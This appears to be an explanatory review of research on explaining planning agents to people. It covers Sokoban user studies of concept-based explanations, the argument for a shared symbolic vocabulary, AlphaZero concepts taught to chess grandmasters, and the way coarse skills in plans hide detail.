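Sreedharan and colleagues tested the explanations on 100 students. Forty of them compared two explanations of why a proposal was worse. When the proposal failed, 19 out of 20 preferred the explanation that named the missing concept to one that only identified the failing action and where it failed. When the proposal cost too much, 16 out of 20 preferred the explanation that used concepts according to the main results, but only 14 did according to the appendix. If 14 is correct, the preference could be due to chance, since at least 14 out of 20 would choose that explanation about 6% of the time if they were choosing at random.

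These results show which explanations people like, but not whether they can use them. The other 60 students were tested on this with a version of Sokoban in which the player must turn on a switch before pushing the box. If they tried to push with the switch off, the game restarted and they received an explanation. One group was told which concept was missing. The other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the areas that most affect a trained agent's output. The highlighted area always included the switch.

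| Explanation | Players | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | 23 | 43.8 s | 35.9 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 s | 52.6 |

Both differences are statistically significant. The researchers excluded 12 players who didn't report looking at the explanations, which could have skewed the comparison.

The experiment is good evidence that a named precondition helps people learn a rule of the game. Someone who knows the rule can also explain why an agent goes to the switch first. But the players solved the puzzle themselves, and nobody asked them to predict an agent's plan or look for mistakes in one. The saliency map was also a weak comparison, because players had to guess what a highlighted patch meant, while "The switch must be on" nearly states the solution.

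### The case for a shared vocabulary

Some of the same researchers argue more generally, in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021), that AI systems should exchange explanations and advice with people in symbols that people already understand, whether or not the systems use symbols in their own reasoning. People could instead learn the system's internal representations, but then they would have to adapt to the machine. The two sides could also exchange raw data, such as videos and recorded movements, but this takes too much mental effort when a task has many steps and explicit rules.

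People may not understand symbols that a robot has learned for itself, which counts against relying on them. Kambhampati and colleagues cite *From Skills to Symbols* as work whose symbols "may not make sense to humans". For example, one robot represented "bottle in the cupboard" as the cooler and its hand both being empty.

The proposed system keeps a model of what the person expects it to do, written in the shared vocabulary, and gives explanations that correct this model. People can use the same vocabulary to give instructions. If a concept is missing, the system asks for it, perhaps after highlighting the relevant part of an image. If people have no such concept, the system may have to teach it to them.

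Even people can find it hard to agree on words. For the Sokoban experiments, Sreedharan and colleagues asked 13 students which concepts mattered in two versions of the game. The researchers dropped four suggestions because they couldn't work out what the students meant.

A more serious objection is that if the vocabulary is separate from the agent's reasoning, an explanation can make sense without reflecting how the agent decides. Suppose the corridor robot can dock with its charger only from just west of the door, and always faces the way it was travelling. It therefore faces east whenever docking works. If the person's vocabulary includes "facing east" but not "west of the door", the system may explain that docking failed because the robot wasn't facing east, even though turning it round wouldn't help.

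The confidence calculation wouldn't reveal this mistake. If the robot faces east half the time, ten successful dockings would raise the probability for "facing east" from 50% to 99.9%. The formula assumes that an irrelevant concept is equally common where the action works and elsewhere, which is false here. Sreedharan and colleagues checked this assumption in the Sokoban game with the switch and found that the frequencies differed by less than two percentage points, but the differences may be larger in other tasks.

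Even a correct precondition describes the agent's model of the world, which the agent may not follow when it acts. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that an explanation could then give people "undeserved trust" in the agent. They suggest that the explanation can still show why one plan is better than another according to the model, however the agent chose.

A symbolic planner largely avoids this second difficulty, because people can read the same operators it plans with. The 2018 robot had this advantage, but its symbols lacked understandable names. SkillWrapper's planner uses predicates with English labels, but the system sometimes applies those labels wrongly.

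People can use a shared vocabulary to give instructions whatever goes on inside the agent, so the objection doesn't defeat the case for having one. The objection matters much more when people want to predict what the agent will do. A person who believes the robot has to face east will make wrong predictions as soon as its heading and position are no longer correlated.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

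The opposite approach is to start with the agent's concepts and teach them to people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four current or former world chess champions.

AlphaZero chooses one move at a time, using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. It has no library of reusable behaviours, so it isn't a skill-based agent. But some of its moves make sense only as part of a longer plan, and Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that motivate such plans.

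They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one from the same search. Write zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ for the numbers inside the network after t moves of the better and worse continuations. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, that satisfies

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t.

Each such v is a candidate concept that is at least as strong throughout the better continuation as in the worse one. They kept a candidate only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions, which removed 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the rest, which didn't seem specific enough to AlphaZero's games rather than human games.

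Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles based on these concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles. They never received a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
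| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, so that Black would advance a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's continuations, and two of four afterwards.

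Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing prediction, since the grandmasters had to match the agent's choices in positions they hadn't seen. But they could also do this by finding the best move, without knowing how AlphaZero chooses. The study had no comparison group that studied other positions, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think players this experienced are less likely to do this. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

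The researchers themselves found the concepts hard to put into words and admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. So people may be able to learn an agent's concept well enough to anticipate some of its choices without being able to explain them. Researchers could try teaching a robot's numbered symbols in the same way, by showing people situations where each symbol is true or false, though most of those people would have far less relevant experience than a world chess champion.

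### Recent studies with people

A brief search for user studies from 2025 and 2026 found none in which people read, explained, predicted or checked the plans of an agent that uses learned skills and symbols, though it may have missed some. *SkillWrapper* reports no such study in its main text, although it calls its representations "human-interpretable". Its English labels make that claim plausible, at least for reading a plan's steps.

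The closest studies are of other kinds of agent. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) presents a robot that talks with groups of people and can explain its decisions in hierarchical or flat form. Twenty participants each compared the two forms for four video clips, and they chose the hierarchical one in 45 of 80 comparisons. This measures preference, as did the first experiment by Sreedharan and colleagues. The paper also compares hierarchical explanations, flat explanations and no explanation, and reports no significant differences.

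In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. They did better with a summary designed to show coordination than with separate diagrams that highlighted each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. The paper points out that such diagrams may mislead. For example, two robots might each choose the left-hand door most often but avoid choosing it at the same time, so someone who read both diagrams correctly could still expect the robots to choose it together.

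*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) compared two ways of training agents by having participants watch videos of the agents and rate how well their behaviour matched written instructions. This resembles looking for errors in a plan, except that participants judged finished behaviour.

Two other studies used tasks that researchers could adapt for skill-based plans. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants read explanations of simulated rescue agents' behaviour and chose each agent's next move. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 37 people who received explanations and 33 who didn't tried to recognise the causes of an agent's failures. Researchers could give people a robot's operators, change the starting situation, and ask which skill the robot will use next. They could also remove a precondition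 from one operator and see whether anyone notices that the resulting plan will fail.

### Short plans and hidden detail

Coarse skills make plans shorter. In the plan for the whole Treasure Game, each skill stands for roughly 90 low-level actions on average, and at the top of the Taxi hierarchy, fetching and delivering a passenger is a single step. Few people would read thousands of low-level actions, so some shortening is essential, but it also removes answers to questions that people may have. Suppose an engineer combined all the skills of the robot with the bottle into one, called "move bottle":

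| Question | Plan with separate skills | Plan with "move bottle" |
|---|---|---|
| What will the robot do first? | open the cooler | no answer |
| Why does it open the cupboard before picking up the bottle? | opening the cupboard requires an empty hand | no such step appears |
| Could its arm knock over a glass on the way? | no answer | no answer |

A person can't answer the last question from either plan, because operators leave out the movements between a skill's start and end. SkillWrapper treats skills as black boxes, so it has no description of those movements to show people.

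For example, with one of the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues trained, the robot slaps the tower aside in a single step of the plan. Someone who read only the symbolic situations before and after that step wouldn't know that the robot was going to hit anything. If the tower were made of glass, the impact would be the most important fact about the plan.

Mistakes in a plan can also be hard to find even when the steps are short and clearly named. SkillWrapper solved only 40% of the hard kitchen problems, so a person who approved every plan that sounded sensible would probably approve many that fail. Trying again wouldn't help much either. The paper gives an average of 6.3 attempted plans per hard problem, and if each unsolved problem counts as ten attempts, the unsolved problems account for 6.0 of that average.

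Keeping the finer levels available can reduce the trade-off. In Konidaris's hierarchy, a person could expand a step such as "swap apple" to see the separate grasps and movements. The lowest level may have no symbols, only a neural network that controls the motors, but a simulated video could show the movement. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that watching such a demonstration takes effort and that people may still not recognise why an action failed.

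The person could also choose the level of detail. Sreedharan and colleagues consider a person who thinks in coarser actions than the agent uses, such as "fetch the bottle" when the agent plans individual arm movements. They suggest that the agent could learn the person's action as an option and simulate it to find where it can start and what it costs. The agent could then answer questions about "fetch the bottle" as a single step, although the person would still need a finer description to know whether the arm will pass near the glass.
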